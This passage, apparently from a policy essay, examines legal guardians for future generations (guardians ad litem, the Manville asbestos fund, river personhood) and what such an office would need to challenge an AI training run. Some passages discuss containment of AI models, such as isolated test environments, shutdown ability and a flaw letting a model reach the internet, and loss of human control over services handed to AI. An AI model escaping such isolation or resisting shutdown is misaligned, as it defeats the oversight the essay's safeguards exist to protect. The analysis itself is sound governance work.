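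On AI, the strategy gives the Commission's ethics advisers one specific task, to make recommendations on "Fair Digital Futures, AI and Digital Public Goods". A citizens' panel that the Commission consulted had asked for limits on the use of AI. The Good Lobby's *Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026) objects that the Commission neither clearly defined intergenerational fairness nor made it an enforceable principle of EU law. Someone who thought an AI policy unfair to future generations could not rely on the strategy in court.

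### Guardians for unborn heirs

Courts in many American states can already appoint a guardian ad litem ("for the suit") to represent people not yet born. Suppose a woman leaves her house in trust for her son to live in, and then for his children, including any born after her death. If the trustees ask a judge to approve a sale of the house, the judge can appoint a guardian for the unborn grandchildren. The guardian reads the accounts, may consult a valuer, and tells the judge whether the sale is fair to the grandchildren. If it is not, the guardian can oppose it and appeal. The trust usually pays the guardian's fees.

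The judge's decision then also binds the grandchildren. Without this procedure, a buyer would risk a challenge to the sale from someone born ten years later.

English judges can appoint a representative for unborn people in disputes about trusts, estates or the meaning of a document, including a statute. In principle, that could cover a dispute over what an AI safety law requires. But the appointment only allows unborn people to be represented in the case, and somebody must still have a legal claim.

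American bankruptcy courts can similarly appoint a representative for people who do not yet know they will need to sue. When the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982, many people who had breathed its dust had not yet fallen ill. The judge appointed a representative for them, who negotiated with the company and with the people who were already sick. Congress later required such a representative in asbestos cases where a plan channels future claims to a compensation fund. But representation did not guarantee enough money. By 1995 the Manville fund was paying only 10% of the value of each claim.

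These guardians can do their job because property or a compensation fund already exists and someone needs the court's approval to deal with it. A company about to train a model does not need court approval to do so. In *Juliana*, James Hansen sued as guardian for future generations without such a fund.

### Guardians for rivers

In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed guardians for nature in his article *Should Trees Have Standing?* He pointed out that companies, ships and towns cannot speak, but lawyers routinely sue in their names. He set out three conditions for a natural object to hold rights of its own: someone can sue on its behalf, the court takes account of injury to the object itself, and the remedy benefits it.

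A farmer whose cattle are killed by a polluted stream can sue, accept a payment and leave the stream as dirty as before. A guardian for the stream would ask for the cost of cleaning it. Similarly, living people who sue an AI company may settle for compensation that does nothing for their descendants, whereas a guardian for those descendants would have to seek a lasting remedy.

Critics could object that nobody knows what a stream wants. Stone answered that he could tell when his lawn needed water more certainly than a government lawyer could tell what "the United States" wants. This reply works well for a lawn but less well for people born after 2100, who may disagree with each other about AI as much as people do today.

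New Zealand put a version of Stone's idea into law in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person to settle a long dispute with the Māori tribes who live along it. The government and the tribes each nominate one of the two guardians who speak for the river. A fund of NZ$30 million supports the river's health, and officials must take account of its legal status in certain decisions. But the guardians have no veto, and the law left existing permits in place, so an electricity company can keep diverting water from the river's headwaters until its permits expire in 2039.

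In March 2017 an Indian court declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, partly because it was unclear whether the guardians would have to compensate people for floods, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July. A law creating a guardian against AI harms would need to settle similar questions of liability, such as whether the guardian would be liable to a company for a delay that turned out to be unnecessary.

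### What a guardian would need to contest a training run

None of the existing offices could challenge a developer's decision to train a dangerous model, as in case B. A legislature that wanted an official to do so would have to provide at least five things.

The guardian must find out about the training run in time. European law is a partial precedent, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training. The notice can come before training ends, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. A guardian would need notice before training starts, perhaps 60 days ahead. A threshold based on computing power would also miss dangerous models trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

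Notice is of little use to a guardian without access to confidential material, including safety tests on earlier models, records of incidents and the plan for containing the new model. California's attorney general complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoena with public information and redacted messages. A guardian should therefore be able to inspect records and question staff, with penalties for a company that refuses. The guardian would have to protect trade secrets and any details that could help someone build a weapon.

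The office needs staff who can understand what the company hands over. An office of 40 people, like Fülöp's, would be large enough, but it would need engineers and biologists as well as lawyers, and AI companies can pay them far more than a public body can. A levy on training runs could help fund the office. A 0.1% levy on a $1 billion run would raise $1 million, about half of the £1.5 million a year on which the Welsh office has operated. The legislature should set the levy by statute so that a company could not threaten to withdraw the money.

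The hardest requirement is a legal standard that a judge can apply. A duty to "consider future generations" would probably fail as the Welsh Act did in the Cymer Afan case. A numerical limit, such as a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000, would be clear, but nobody can yet measure a model's risk that precisely. Specific duties would be easier to enforce. A statute could forbid a company to start training a model until it had isolated the test environment, let outsiders try to break the isolation, and shown that it could shut the model down. The company should have to prove that it did these things, since it holds the evidence.

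A guardian for future generations needs a court that can act quickly, examine secret evidence and order a temporary halt. Israel's experience suggests that even a short delay gives an official bargaining power. That is also a reason to limit the halt, which might lapse after 30 days unless a judge extended it.

Suppose a company gives notice on 1 March that it will start training on 1 May. The guardian's engineers discover that the test environment can reach the internet through a known software flaw. The company says it will repair the flaw later. The guardian applies to the court, which orders the company to repair it before training begins. The statute already requires isolation and the flaw is easy to demonstrate, so the judge does not have to estimate the chance of human extinction.

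The guardian would find it much harder to stop a company that had met every specific duty but planned to train a model that might still be dangerous. A judge could block that project only if the statute also set a limit on the remaining risk. The guardian's power would also stop at the border, so an office in California could do far more about OpenAI than one in Cardiff, and neither could do much about a developer in China.

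### The democratic objection

A guardian who can go to court is unelected and may obstruct an elected government. Future people cannot vote the guardian out, and living voters may have no direct way to do so. The guardian may also mistake personal opinions for the wishes of people not yet born, a problem already recognised by lawyers who represent future generations. Members of the Knesset had a reasonable complaint if a commissioner could delay a bill that most of them supported.

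One reply is that democracies already give independent officials power over long-term matters. Central banks, for example, set interest rates because politicians facing an election may be tempted to cut them too far. But the public can usually check a central bank's performance against a target, such as 2% inflation. A guardian's performance could be harder to check, because nobody can count the disasters it might have prevented.

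A guardian who could delay only irreversible decisions would protect the democratic choices of later majorities. The next parliament can repeal an ordinary bad law. But if a government hands essential institutions to AI systems and later generations cannot take them back, today's majority has deprived every later majority of a choice. Such decisions are hard to identify in advance, because a company or government will usually say that it can reverse course.

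The objection is also weaker when a company makes the decision, because no electorate voted for a particular training run. If a legislature set the safety duties and the guardian only asked a judge to enforce them, the guardian would be carrying out an elected body's decision. The legislature could still change the duties or abolish the office, as Israel's did. Giving the guardian a protected budget and a term longer than one parliament would make retaliation harder while leaving voters with the final say.

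### The test cases before a guardian

Case A, where a scoring system overcharges five million people, does not need a guardian of this kind. The victims are alive, and consumer and data protection authorities have better powers. The Welsh commissioner could advise a council that used the scores, but could not order refunds.

In case B, where a model has a small chance of causing mass harm, a guardian with all five things described above could act before anyone was hurt and without finding a claimant in particular danger. The guardian would be most useful against careless testing, which is also where attorneys general have the best evidence. It would get information earlier than they do, since a state usually begins to investigate after something has gone wrong.

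These offices exist for situations like case C, where the main losses fall on people not yet born. If the Welsh government planned to hand an essential service to AI systems, the commissioner could review the plan and publish recommendations. Ministers would have to respond but could still go ahead. Hungary's first commissioner might have taken such a plan to court if it threatened the environment, but would have had a weaker case if the loss was political freedom. To cover case C, a legislature would have to write the loss of political freedom into the guardian's mandate, for example by requiring the government to show that people could take back control of the service and to test this regularly.
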